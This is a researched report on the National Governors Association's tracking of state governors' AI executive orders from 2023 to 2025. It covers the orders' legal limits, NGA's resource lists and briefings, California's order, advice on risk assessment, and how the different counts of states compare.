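# The National Governors Association's Tracking and Analysis of State AI Executive Orders

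## The association, governors' executive orders and the first lists (2023 to January 2024)

The National Governors Association (NGA) is the bipartisan organization of the governors of the 55 US states, territories and commonwealths. Since 2023 many of those governors have signed executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to set rules for how their own agencies use it. An executive order is a written instruction that a governor issues without a vote of the legislature. NGA has collected the orders, described what they have in common and briefed governors' staff and lawyers on them, but it cannot tell a governor what to put in one.

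### The association and its research arm

Governors founded the National Governors Association (NGA) in 1908, after a meeting with President Theodore Roosevelt about conservation. Under the rules in the association's *A Governor's Guide to NGA* (2013), the chair alternates each year between the two major parties, and the vice chair comes from the other party. The chair's party holds four of the nine seats on the executive committee. A formal joint position on federal policy needs the votes of two-thirds of the governors attending the closing session of a meeting.

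The AI lists come from the staff of the NGA Center for Best Practices (the NGA Center), which governors set up in 1997 to do policy research and advise their offices. State dues pay for NGA's lobbying, whereas the NGA Center, according to the 2013 guide, is funded by federal grants and contracts, fees, foundation money and yearly contributions from companies. The National Press Foundation's *A Governing Laboratory for the States* recounts how Timothy Blute of the NGA Center told a group of journalists that its purpose is to let states learn from the results of what other states try. The AI lists serve that purpose in a very simple way, by linking to other states' AI orders.

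### What a governor's order can and cannot do

According to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*, governors draw the power to issue orders from state constitutions, statutes and court rulings, or from the implied powers of their office. The basis varies by state. The Council of State Governments' table for 2023 lists a constitutional basis for South Dakota, a constitutional and statutory one for Pennsylvania, and a mix of statute, implied power and case law for Rhode Island. Governors use orders to respond to emergencies, create study groups and manage the executive branch. The AI orders of 2023 fall into the last two categories.

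The Washington State Attorney General's *AGO 1991 No. 21* (1991) gives a careful account of how much legal force a governor's executive order has. A state senator had asked whether the governor could protect wetlands by order, without a statute. The attorney general distinguished between kinds of order. Some only state a policy and are meant to persuade. Others tell agencies what the governor wants done. These also lack the force of law, but an agency head whom the governor can dismiss will normally comply. An order has the force of law only where a statute or the constitution gives the governor power to act. One example is a curfew in a declared emergency, which it is a crime to break in Washington. The attorney general found no such statute for wetlands, so the order could only express policy and direct agency heads.

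LexisNexis' *The Power of Executive Orders* largely agrees with that account, although its view looks broader. It says that orders have the force of law, and that agencies treat them that way, provided the governor acts in accordance with the legal source that authorizes the order. States differ slightly. Courts in Massachusetts and New Hampshire grant governors some inherent power, which Washington's supreme court declined to do in 1898. The attorney general found the authorities essentially unanimous that an order cannot override a statute.

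A governor can therefore tell a state agency how to use a chatbot but cannot, by order alone, write general law for the companies that build chatbots. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom addressed the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) to agencies and departments "subject to my authority". He signed the order, which covers generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content), on 6 September 2023. Newsom gave the agencies 60 days to report their high-risk uses of the technology. The order does not give anyone a right to enforce it against the state in court.

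Such an order can still affect companies indirectly. Newsom told agencies to update the state's procurement and contract terms by January 2025, which affects any firm that wants to sell AI to California. He also told agency lawyers to consider how generative AI affects the regulatory matters they already handle, and to recommend changes. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Newsom Issues Executive Order on Use, Procurement, and Development* (2023) advised California companies to expect the resulting studies and guidelines to shape later rules for the private sector. The legal limit has not changed. DLA Piper (2026) read a newer California order as a set of instructions to agencies that creates no immediately binding duties for private companies.

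Governors also face limits inside government. In a majority of states voters elect the attorney general, the secretary of state and the treasurer separately, and in 14 states they elect the head of the education department, according to the National Governors Association. A governor who cannot dismiss these officials presumably has to persuade them. Some states also involve the legislature. In Alaska, for example, the governor must submit an order to both houses if it changes the executive branch and needs the force of law, according to a fact sheet by the Wyoming Legislature (2024).

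Finally, a successor can revoke an order with a signature. Many orders survive a change of governor, and the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Gubernatorial Documents* page links to a separate collection of former governors' orders that are still in effect. The clearest example of a revoked AI order is federal. Route Fifty's *States must 'keep delivering' amid new Trump AI order* (2025) reported that President Donald Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's AI order early in his new term.

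### Why the orders began in the second half of 2023

The earliest order on NGA's lists is Wisconsin's, which Governor Tony Evers signed on 23 August 2023. Four more governors had signed orders by 25 September. Two of the five governors, those of Oklahoma and Virginia, were Republicans.

The National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for the governors' actions: the federal government had not regulated AI, and public interest in it had risen sharply, as measured by Google searches. The rise in interest explains the timing better, since the lack of federal rules was not new in 2023. Generative AI, however, had recently become available to anyone, including state employees. MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, quoted the state chief information officers' association, NASCIO, as linking the new state policies to the "mass availability"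 of these tools over the preceding year. AI first appeared among the officers' top ten priorities in the list for 2024, according to NASCIO (2024). The Office of the Governor of Virginia's announcement of the state's directive, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Directive on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also starts its argument with the widespread availability of AI products.

Governors issued orders instead of asking for laws partly out of caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* (2023) reported that Newsom and California's lawmakers were wary of regulating a technology they might not fully understand, and of hurting businesses that the state's economy depends on. An order to a governor's own agencies avoids most of that risk. It can also give the state time to study AI, and the task forces in these orders do that and report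 to the governor. Bauer (2023), in *Evers creates task force to study AI's effect on Wisconsin workforce*, reported that Evers wanted an action plan in time for the state budget of early 2025, about sixteen months away. Bauer also observed that states making similar moves often dealt with their own governments before restricting the private sector.

Some states legislated instead, which was slower than issuing an executive order because it required a vote. In the summer of 2023, Texas created an AI advisory council by statute, and Connecticut enacted a law calling for an AI inventory, a list of the AI systems that agencies use and their purposes. Legislators were also organizing across state lines. Graham, who described a surge of executive orders and state legislation, counted more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states at a meeting on common approaches.

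### The webinar of 6 September 2023

On the day Newsom signed his order, the NGA Center held an online event for state officials with a center at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to the event write-up, the National Governors Association's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (AI) in State Government*, Sean Gallagher of AAAS told the audience that there were no overarching federal regulations on responsible AI. The federal government had produced softer measures, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023.

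Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, then explained how generative AI differed from the older systems that states already used for prediction. When she asked one system for her biography, it invented awards for her. She also warned that users could easily get around the technical guardrails, and that bias was harder to inspect in these models than in traditional ones. But she advised states to start using the technology immediately, in closed test settings, so that they would be ready to adapt.

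Technology officers from Washington, Ohio and Utah described their states' work on AI. Washington was already using it to detect wildfires, Ohio to predict fraud in unemployment insurance, and Utah to identify livestock brands. Washington had published interim guidelines on generative AI, and Utah was drafting a policy. None of the three had a governor's AI order on NGA's lists, then or in January 2024, so a state could evidently begin using and governing AI without one.

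In the same write-up, the NGA Center announced that it had compiled a resource list on AI and asked governors' offices and others to contribute. It intended the list for governors' advisers, procurement officials, chief information officers, and the offices that run automated systems for benefits, hiring or fraud detection.

### The State Resource List

Two versions of the list survive. The National Governors Association's *State Resource List* (2023) is Version 4.0, dated 18 October 2023, and its *State Resource List* (2024) is Version 6.0, dated 11 January 2024. Both have the same five headings: federal activities, state executive branch activities, state legislative actions, local activities, and resources and technical assistance. Both also name an NGA Center staff member to whom readers can send additions, next to a disclaimer that the list "is not meant to be complete or comprehensive".

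Governors' orders are listed together with other state executive branch activities under one heading. Version 4.0 has entries for twelve states under that heading, five of which include an order or directive from the governor. Version 6.0 has entries for sixteen states, eight of which include orders.

| State | Governor's instrument | Date | Version 4.0 | Version 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Executive Order 211 | 23 August 2023 | Yes | Yes |
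| California | Executive Order N-12-23 | 6 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Executive Order 2023-19 | 20 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia | Executive Directive 5 | 20 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Executive Order 2023-24 | 25 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey | Executive Order 346 | 10 October 2023 | No | Yes |
| Oregon | Executive Order 23-26 | 28 November 2023 | Not yet signed | Yes |
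| Maryland | Executive Order 01.01.2024.02 | 8 January 2024 | Not yet signed | Yes |

The totals include Virginia, which issued an executive directive, a similar instruction under another name. Counting only executive orders would give four states in October and seven in January.

New Jersey is the one clear omission among the orders. Governor Phil Murphy issued his on 10 October 2023, effective the same day, according to the State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 346* (2023), but NGA's list, dated eight days later, omits it. That gap is short, but others are longer and harder to excuse. New Hampshire's code of ethics for AI dates from June 2023 and appears only in Version 6.0. Ohio and Utah, whose officials had spoken at NGA's webinar, appear in neither version. In January 2024 the list still linked to an August 2022 draft of the NIST framework, a year after NIST had released the framework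 itself.

However, Version 6.0 includes a three-day-old Maryland order and a one-day-old Tennessee announcement. The delay therefore varied, so readers could not correct for it. The most likely explanation is that NGA's staff added whatever they noticed or received and rarely reviewed older entries. For instance, the entries on state legislation are the same in both versions.

The lists also mix executive orders with other documents, so counting each of the sixteen states in Version 6.0 as an executive order would double the true figure. Kansas is listed for an information technology office's policy on generative AI, Vermont for an ethics code and a report on its AI inventory, and Colorado for a draft insurance regulation. New York's entry in Version 6.0 is a press announcement of a proposed computing consortium, and Tennessee's newest entry announces legislation that the governor planned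 to propose. Documents with similar titles can also come from different offices. Maine's "Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03" came from the state's technology office, while Virginia's "Executive Directive Number Five" came from the governor.

NGA did not analyze the orders in these lists. Some entries in Version 6.0 have a line of description, such as a note that Oklahoma's order creates a task force, but most have only a title, a date and a link. A governor's lawyer would have had to read all eight orders to learn which ones required an AI inventory or set deadlines. The lists are best used as a minimum count, showing that at least eight governors had issued orders by 11 January 2024.

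The number was soon out of date. On 18 January, Governor Glenn Youngkin followed his directive with a full executive order that put AI standards and education guidelines into effect, the Office of the Governor of Virginia announced in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By 27 February, the National Governors Association was citing "at least a dozen" governors with AI orders in its *Briefing on Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

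Version 6.0 seems to have been the last. After a second webinar, in December 2023, NGA promised in *Mitigating AI Risks in State Government* that the list would continue to expand, but no later version has been found. NGA did not mention the list in its account of the February briefing or in *Navigating the GenAI Frontier*, its September 2024 review of a year of AI events. It may have kept updating the list privately for governors' offices.

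## What the orders had in common and what the association advised (December 2023 to February 2024)

NGA first analyzed the orders on 27 February 2024, when it devoted its monthly briefing for governors' legal counsel to AI. Its earlier State Resource List had provided only links. The write-up of the briefing described the orders under five headings: establishment of AI initiatives, task force composition, focus areas, objectives, and deliverables.

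NGA named no states in this analysis and gave almost no counts, generally using words such as "most" and "some" instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a chart by a nonprofit that studies data privacy, allows a partial check. Of the eight states it covers as of 6 December 2023, seven had an order or directive from the governor, and Kansas had a technology office memo that the governor applied to the executive branch.

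### The five headings

NGA reported that "nearly all" orders create a task force or other body to study AI in state government. These bodies usually write guidelines, trainings or general recommendations for agencies. Other orders set up formal partnerships with universities or companies, or put one agency or official in charge of AI policy. "Nearly all" slightly overstates the share among the earliest orders. In the chart, five of the seven governors' instruments create such a body, while California's and Virginia's give the work to existing agencies. At least five more governors had signed orders by the time of the briefing, which may have raised the share.

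NGA also wrote, without qualification, that the orders define the AI technologies they discuss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A Blueprint for the Future*, an article published with the chart, found that only Kansas and Pennsylvania explicitly defined generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with NGA's statement. The definition determines which tools an order covers. Pennsylvania's includes code, simulations and video as well as text and images.

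According to NGA, the task forces generally include the officials in charge of technology, information, data, privacy or innovation. Some orders add the governor's homeland security advisor and other staff. Depending on the subject, members may also come from departments of education, workforce, commerce or budget, and some task forces include departments of diversity, equity and inclusion. Only a few include the attorney general's office or members of the legislature. This is a weakness if a task force wants to recommend rules for companies, since legislators would have to pass them and attorneys general would often have to enforce them. Everyone NGA mentioned works in government, although New Jersey's task force, according to the chart, must consult outside experts and ask for public input.

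According to NGA, most orders focus on the responsible use of generative AI in state government, and some set out principles for agencies. NGA included training for state employees, workforce development, modernization and efficiency in this focus on state operations. Some orders also look at economic growth and education, and NGA mentioned data privacy and the protection of historically vulnerable and marginalized communities. The Future of Privacy Forum found a similar emphasis. Five of its eight states dealt only with generative AI, while Oklahoma, Oregon and Virginia also covered other kinds.

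The objectives largely repeat the focus areas. Governors wanted to know how their agencies were already using AI and to understand its opportunities and "potential impacts". They also wanted government to be more efficient and agencies to use AI for the public good in transparent, secure, impartial and equitable ways.

The deliverables are the most useful part for someone drafting an order, because they are what an agency has to produce. Most orders with task forces require a report or action plan for the governor, with recommendations on the ethical and responsible use of AI. The report may include an inventory of current uses, their impacts and future opportunities. Some orders spread the work over years, while others set a single date. A task force may also have to suggest changes to procurement, find opportunities for public-private partnerships, or write the principles and standards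 that the order leaves out. Many orders require training for state employees, and at least one requires every agency to designate a person to become an AI expert. That order is presumably Oklahoma's, the only state order in the chart with such a requirement.

### Task forces, training, risk assessments and pilots

The February analysis supports the statements that governors' orders commonly set up task forces and require training, but for training, it groups two different activities together. The orders of California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania provide for training state employees, such as teaching a caseworker to check a chatbot's answer. Wisconsin's order is mostly about workforce development, which means preparing residents for a changing job market.

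NGA wrote in February of studying "potential impacts", and used the term "risk management" only in a list of subjects on which governors' lawyers might have to advise. A general study of what AI could do to state government is different from a risk assessment of one system before an agency uses it. NGA's write-up of its December 2023 webinar does cover assessments of that kind, but as a speaker's advice to states, so it doesn't support the claim that the orders of this period typically required them. In the chart, California's is the only governor's order for which the Future of Privacy Forum mentions impact assessments.

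The February analysis does not discuss pilots, which are limited trials of an AI tool in government before wider use. Other NGA documents mention pilots in Virginia and Pennsylvania.

In Virginia, the governor's directive itself called for pilots. Schulte (2023), in *ORM, VITA to establish use standards, look for testing opportunities*, reported that Governor Youngkin gave the state's Office of Regulatory Management and its chief information officer until 15 December 2023 to review AI standards and opportunities for pilots in four areas. The National Governors Association listed these as legal protections, policy standards, IT safeguards, and the implications for schools and universities. Andrew Wheeler, the regulatory office's director, represented Virginia at NGA's December webinar. Ideas for pilots included chatbots for government services and a tool to help the housing department search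 more than 700,000 building codes (presumably individual provisions) for overlapping requirements. When Youngkin issued his full executive order in January 2024, the Office of the Governor of Virginia announced $600,000 in proposed funds for pilots in state agencies.

Pennsylvania's pilot came about less directly. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that the idea came from the Generative AI Governing Board, which Governor Josh Shapiro's order had created in September 2023. The Governor's Office announced the pilot on 9 January 2024, and the National Governors Association added it to the State Resource List two days later. The office described the pilot, which used a business version of ChatGPT, as the first use of generative AI tools by Pennsylvania's state employees. In 2025, the state reported that more than 175 employees had taken part and that users saved an average of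 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day, according to a summary of its news release in the Digital Government Hub's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* (2025). The figure comes from the administration that ran the pilot, and it measures time saved, not the quality of the work. The state then planned to buy a set of AI tools for all its agencies.

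Pennsylvania's case may partly explain why NGA left pilots out of its February analysis, because a pilot that a task force recommends after an order is signed will not appear in the order's text. But Virginia's directive and California's order both mention pilots, so leaving them out is still a gap in the analysis.

### California's order as an example

California's Executive Order N-12-23 is a good test of the headings because it is long and specific. The Future of Privacy Forum called it the "most prescriptive" of the state orders and Wisconsin's the least prescriptive.

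| NGA's heading | What California's order contains |
|---|---|
| Establishment of AI initiatives | No task force. Existing agencies do the work, and two of them pursue a formal partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University |
| Task force composition | Does not apply. Each agency appoints a senior manager to run its inventory |
| Focus areas | Generative AI in state government, employees' skills, vulnerable communities, and threats to critical infrastructure |
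| Objectives | Find beneficial uses, understand the risks, and make services more efficient and equitable |
| Deliverables | Reports, guidelines, an inventory, test environments, training and new contract terms, with deadlines from November 2023 to January 2025 |

California's order fits NGA's headings on focus areas and objectives fairly well, but the headings on establishment and composition are mostly written for a task force, which California did not create. NGA allowed for orders that give the work to an agency or set up a university partnership. Even so, a lawyer who used the headings as a template would start by choosing committee members, although California's governor demanded a great deal without a committee.

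Besides the inventory of high-risk uses, California's order required a report within 60 days on generative AI's most promising uses and their risks. Agencies had to pay particular attention to "consequential" decisions, such as those on access to essential goods and services. By March 2024, security agencies had to analyze how generative AI could threaten the state's energy infrastructure, including the possibility of mass casualties, and then give the governor a classified briefing. NGA's analysis includes nothing that corresponds to this threat analysis.

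The technology department also had until March 2024 to set up "sandboxes", closed environments in which agencies could test AI tools. Agencies had to consider pilots by July, and any pilot had to measure whether AI improved residents' access to services and whether it helped employees do their jobs. Training for state workers was also due in July and had to cover fabricated text and bias as well as how to use the tools.

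Several of these deadlines slipped. The report on benefits and risks was due within 60 days, by 5 November 2023. The governor's office released it on 21 November, although the governor may have received it earlier. Guidelines on procurement, use and training were due in January 2024 and appeared in March, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*. Such delays are not surprising for a new technology, and the deadlines made them visible. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists no compliance deadline for Wisconsin's order.

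### The advice of December 2023

The February analysis describes the orders without recommending any of their contents. Governors' staff could get advice from a webinar on the risks of AI in state government, which the NGA Center and AAAS had held two months earlier. The advice came from Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. NGA published her points but did not adopt them as its own position.

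Reeve Givens began with harms that had already happened. In one state, a system meant to detect unemployment insurance fraud seems to have wrongly accused between 20,000 and 40,000 people, who immediately lost their benefits and faced large fines. She also described wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, and bias in systems that inform bail and probation decisions. None of these is a typical use of generative AI, the main subject of most of the orders, so an order that covers only generative AI would not address them.

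She advised agencies to determine whether an AI tool affects anyone's rights or safety before developing or deploying it. If it does, the state should require an impact assessment, a test in real conditions, an independent evaluation, continuous monitoring, a threshold for human review, and training for the operators. For tools that affect rights, the state should also require tests for discrimination before and after deployment, consultation with the affected groups, and notice to individuals when AI meaningfully influences a decision about them.

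Reeve Givens's most directly legal point was about due process. She said that most lawsuits over government AI had arisen because agencies used an automated tool affecting people's rights without giving proper public notice, or used it inconsistently or carelessly. That can violate due process or the laws on how agencies make decisions. NGA's February write-up did not mention due process, even though the briefing was for lawyers.

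She also advised states to make agencies list their uses of AI, mark the ones that affect rights and safety, and report outcomes in a standard format. Each agency should have a chief AI officer, a role that an existing data or privacy officer could take on. When agencies buy AI, they should be able to test it, keep control of their data and see enough of how the system works to meet due process requirements. The rest of her advice concerned other people's misuse of AI, such as for election misinformation and consumer fraud.

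Reeve Givens drew much of this from a draft memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. In the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Young (2023) proposed rules that would bind federal departments but not states. OMB took public comments until 5 December 2023, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memorandum in March 2024.

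The final version lasted about a year. On 3 April 2025 it was rescinded and replaced by *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from President Trump's budget director (Vought 2025). The new memorandum has a different tone, with much about removing bureaucratic barriers, but it keeps the chief AI officers, the inventories and a set of minimum practices for risky systems. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. The 2025 memorandum merged the separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test such systems before deployment, write impact assessments, monitor performance and allow for human intervention. In mid-2026 the White House still listed the 2025 memorandum, and no later memorandum on its list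 had a title suggesting a replacement. A state that followed Reeve Givens's advice in 2023 would therefore have a system quite close to the current federal one.

NGA does not appear to have published a drafting guide or a model order to go with this advice. Its April 2025 briefing describes orders without offering a model. In the outline in *Working Group on AI & the Future of Work*, NGA promised governors "potential principles" by November 2026, but no text for an order. The five headings can still serve as a checklist of what other governors had included, but they are not a recommendation. A governor who covered all five could still leave out most of what Reeve Givens advised.

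### Whether to use AI at all

In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* argued that too many state leaders go straight to the "how" of AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate at all, a criticism that applies to both the orders and NGA's description of them. The memo, which gives its author's personal views, proposes four steps. An agency first works out with the community what problem it wants to solve. It then publishes an impact assessment for comment, and goes ahead only if the evidence shows that the public benefit substantially outweighs the potential harm. Finally, it reviews the system within two years and stops using it if the benefit no longer substantially outweighs the harm.

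Michigan is the memo's most expensive example and probably the case Reeve Givens had described. The state abandoned a $47 million system for detecting unemployment fraud after 93% of its fraud findings turned out to be false. It paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and another $78 million for a new system.

The deliverables that NGA listed in February 2024 largely support the criticism. The typical report to the governor is about the "ethical and responsible use" of AI, which presupposes that agencies will use it. An inventory of current uses covers tools that agencies have already adopted. A study of impacts could lead an agency to reject a tool, but NGA did not describe any order that makes approval depend on the result. Even Pennsylvania's pilot was meant to show employees "where and how" they could use generative AI safely.

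California's order is a partial exception. It told agencies to write guidelines on how generative AI affects vulnerable communities, and said that these "shall inform whether and how" an agency deploys a particular tool. The sandboxes were also meant to inform decisions about use. The Federation of American Scientists credits California for the guidelines, but notes that they apply only to generative AI and that many of their provisions are recommendations. They also came out late, in December 2024 instead of July. California had announced partnerships to use generative AI that May, so at least some decisions to go ahead seem to have come before the guidance on whether to do so.

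Starting with "how" has some merit. State employees could open a chatbot in a browser whatever their governor decided, so rules on confidential data and on checking the output were urgent. The proposed process would also be slow, because it applies to any system that could affect people's rights, opportunity, well-being, safety or security, a very broad category, and requires community consultation before an agency buys anything. But a state could also pause its use of AI first. The Maine directive on the State Resource List imposed a moratorium on generative AI in state government while the state studied the risks. Governors' staff could easily have missed that option, since the list gives only the directive's title.

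## The updated survey and how its counts compare (March 2024 to April 2025)

NGA did not name any states in its account of the February 2024 briefing. Six weeks later, *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states with "executive orders and other state executive branch activities" since August 2023. The archive of the National Governors Association (2024) dates this commentary to 8 April 2024.

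The "other activities" vary a lot. In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey had just signed an order creating a task force to study AI's effects on state employees, residents, businesses and universities. In West Virginia, the only activity the National Governors Association (NGA) described was a partnership with GATC Health, whose AI platform the state hoped would speed up drug discovery. The partnership uses AI but sets no rules for agencies. Tennessee's governor had signed a law protecting artists from AI imitations. The start date is also approximate, since NGA's own resource list includes a New Hampshire ethics code from June 2023.

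Much of the commentary is quotations from governors' annual speeches. Kay Ivey of Alabama, for example, promised proper use of AI while admitting that she did not "know a lick" about it. The commentary is closer to publicity than to a survey, and a lawyer could not have used it to tell which states had orders.

### The meetings of September 2024

On 25 and 26 September 2024, the National Governors Association (NGA) held a meeting on generative AI for governors' offices at the Washington office of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Officials from seven states and staff from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft spoke. NGA chose speakers from New Jersey, Utah, Minnesota and Tennessee for a roundtable on success stories. Of those four states, only New Jersey is on NGA's 2025 list of states with AI executive orders.

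The first day included a roundtable on managing risks. The second day's four workshops for state officials covered adoption: setting goals, selecting high-impact uses, preparing the organization, and choosing two or three critical actions. NGA does not mention deciding when an agency should avoid AI in its workshop descriptions.

Governors' lawyers met separately in Burlington, Vermont, on 26 and 27 September. More than 70 representatives from 34 states and territories attended, according to the National Governors Association's *2024 Governors’ Legal Counsel Convening*, and regulating AI was one of eight topics. The event overlapped by a day with the meeting on generative AI, so the lawyers who draft orders could not easily attend all of that meeting.

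### The briefing of 29 April 2025

NGA returned to the orders at its monthly legal counsel briefing in April 2025, and this time it named the states. NGA's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence* reports that governors in at least fourteen states had issued AI orders over the previous two years. Eight of those states already had a governor's order or directive on the January 2024 resource list: California, Maryland, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin. The other six were Alabama, Maine, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Rhode Island and Washington.

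NGA's summary of the orders had barely changed since February 2024 and still described task forces, inventories, training, guidance for agencies and reports to the governor. Most of the new material covered what governors had done besides signing orders. Several had appointed chief AI officers, directors or advisors to lead strategy, set up governance and ensure responsible deployment. Governors and other state leaders had also created AI centers of excellence and hubs, which work on research and innovation and may help agencies evaluate proposed uses of AI or reduce their risks.

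NGA did not say how many states had these posts and centers, or which ones. Some states created such posts without an order. Minnesota has a director of AI and Vermont has a chief data and AI officer, both of whom spoke at the September meeting, but neither state is among the fourteen.

The National Governors Association also described state governments as both users and regulators of AI. Its examples of government use include facial recognition, predictive policing, risk assessment in bail and sentencing, student monitoring, and benefits eligibility decisions. Most of these are older predictive systems, not generative AI. The list also includes commercial data practices in employment and housing, which look more like areas where states regulate companies, usually by statute.

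NGA's nine themes in state legislation include much that an executive order cannot reach. Like governors, lawmakers were working on oversight of state agencies and on task forces. They were also working on consumer protection, data privacy, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, companion chatbots, prices set by algorithms, and the duties of companies that develop or deploy AI. Most of these measures had only been proposed. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 AI measures introduced in the 2025 sessions, of which 22 had passed by 27 June.

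### How the definition changes the count

NGA's April 2025 list has six fewer states than its April 2024 list because NGA narrowed what it was counting, not because states withdrew their orders. The later list omits Colorado, Kansas, New Hampshire, New York, Tennessee, Vermont and West Virginia, and adds only Mississippi. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, signed an order after a bill to create a task force failed, according to a headline on the *Executive Order* page of StateScoop, a news outlet.

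The Future of Privacy Forum's December 2023 count has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The organization counted eight states with "executive orders (EO) or policy memos" in its chart, but called all eight documents executive orders in the accompanying article. Leaving out the Kansas memo gives seven states, and leaving out Virginia's directive as well gives six. NGA's January 2024 resource list also yields eight states with an order or directive from the governor, but Maryland takes the place of Kansas.

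*CDT's Spotlight on State Level AI Initiatives* (2025) gives another count, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the digital rights group whose chief executive had advised states at NGA's December 2023 webinar. CDT staff reviewed orders on government use of AI from 13 states and the District of Columbia. The District has a mayor and no governor, so it would not appear in NGA's count.

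| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum | December 2023 | Governors' orders and directives, plus one policy memo | 8 states |
| National Governors Association | February 2024 | Executive orders | At least 12 governors |
| National Governors Association | April 2024 | Orders and other executive branch activities | 20 states |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | January 2025 | Orders on government use of AI | 13 states and D.C. |
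| National Governors Association | April 2025 | Executive orders | At least 14 states |
| Brookings | Mid-2025 | States studying AI through a special group or a standing committee | 34 states |

The two NGA counts are the ones to compare over time. They rose from at least twelve orders to at least fourteen in fourteen months, which suggests that the first wave was mostly over by spring 2024. Both figures are minimums, so the true increase could be larger, but they show nothing like the pace of autumn 2023, when a new state issued an order every few weeks.

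Brookings' much higher figure is the number of states that had assigned a group or committee to study AI. Of these 34 states, 24 had created a group and ten had given the job to a standing committee. Government Technology noted that legislatures set up some of these groups and governors set up others, so the number of task forces is a poor guide to the number of executive orders.

Even a count limited to executive orders requires some judgment. NGA included Rhode Island among the fourteen, although a year earlier it had described that state's order as creating a single structure for data governance. It also included Maine, whose entry on the January 2024 resource list was a directive from the state's technology office, so either the governor issued an order later or NGA used a looser definition.

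Louisiana is not on the list, but Pelican Institute's *Understanding the State Government's Use of AI Executive Order* describes two orders from Governor Jeff Landry on the state's use of AI, one an amended version of the other. They may well have been issued after April 2025, in which case NGA did not overlook them. They would count as two documents but one state. An order's subject can also be hard to classify. Teale (2026), in *Governors take major actions on AI*, included a Virginia order on data center standards, which someone counting rules for agencies' use of AI would probably leave out.

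The fourteen named states are the most useful of these results for a governor's office looking for orders to copy. The figure of 20 is better evidence of governors' interest in AI than of rules they had set for it.

### What changed in NGA's wording

The National Governors Association (NGA) reused much of its February 2024 text in April 2025. In 2024, it wrote that governors could encourage the "ethical use" of AI, and in 2025 it changed this to "responsible use". The edit is small because NGA had already used "responsible" many times in 2024, and in 2025 it still listed "ethical governance and use" among the issues that might involve governors' lawyers.

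The 2025 update also omits two passages about equity, one on protecting marginalized communities and one on the diversity, equity and inclusion departments in some task forces. Both were part of the analysis under five headings, which NGA dropped entirely without giving a reason. NGA did mention "fairness and equity" elsewhere as one of the issues that state bills address.

NGA's 2025 version has some additions that matter to lawyers. It includes "constitutional questions" in the list of legal issues, which presumably covers the due process problems missing from the 2024 version, and it urges states to take time to understand AI's "potential negative or dangerous impacts". But a lawyer drafting an order in 2025 would have learned more from the 2024 version about what other states' orders contained.

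### What the Center for Democracy and Technology tested

NGA described what orders typically contain, while CDT compared the orders with one another and judged how well they dealt with risks to the public. CDT published its analysis in January 2025, three months before NGA's second briefing. Reeve Givens (2025) listed it among the January releases in *What We've Learned in the Last Week*, an email to supporters.

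Maddy Dwyer, the CDT policy analyst who reviewed the orders, found that states generally wrote their own definitions of AI and that only a few referred to the federal one, according to StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency*. NGA had not examined whether the definitions agreed.

Differences in how orders define AI can determine whether an order applies to a system. *Maryland State Executive Order 01.01.2024.02 (Use of AI in Maryland State Government)* (2024) uses a definition from federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and defines generative AI separately. Pennsylvania's order defines only generative AI. A program that scores benefit claims for possible fraud would count as AI in Maryland but probably fall outside Pennsylvania's order. Dwyer recommended that government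 bodies within a state align their definitions.

Dwyer also found that the orders tend to favor planning and pilots before wider use. CDT's analysis fills a gap here, because NGA's April 2025 briefing still did not cover pilots. One of the analysis's seven recommendations was that pilots have clear goals and appropriate safeguards. More than a year later, Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) found that most states were at an early stage and that very few had fully built AI into their core operations with robust measurement.

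The most critical finding is that only Maryland, Oregon and Washington explicitly make civil rights a priority, though many orders include related ideas such as fairness. Maryland's order, for instance, directs agencies to take steps against harmful bias so that their use of AI does not lead to discrimination or disparate impact (unequal effects on legally protected groups).

This is a fairly strict test of wording. California is not among the three states, yet StateScoop reported that CDT praised California's order for directing agencies to ensure ethical outcomes for marginalized communities. Civil rights laws also apply to state agencies whether or not an order mentions them. But an order sets a task force's agenda, and a task force not told to look at discrimination could easily spend its time on efficiency.

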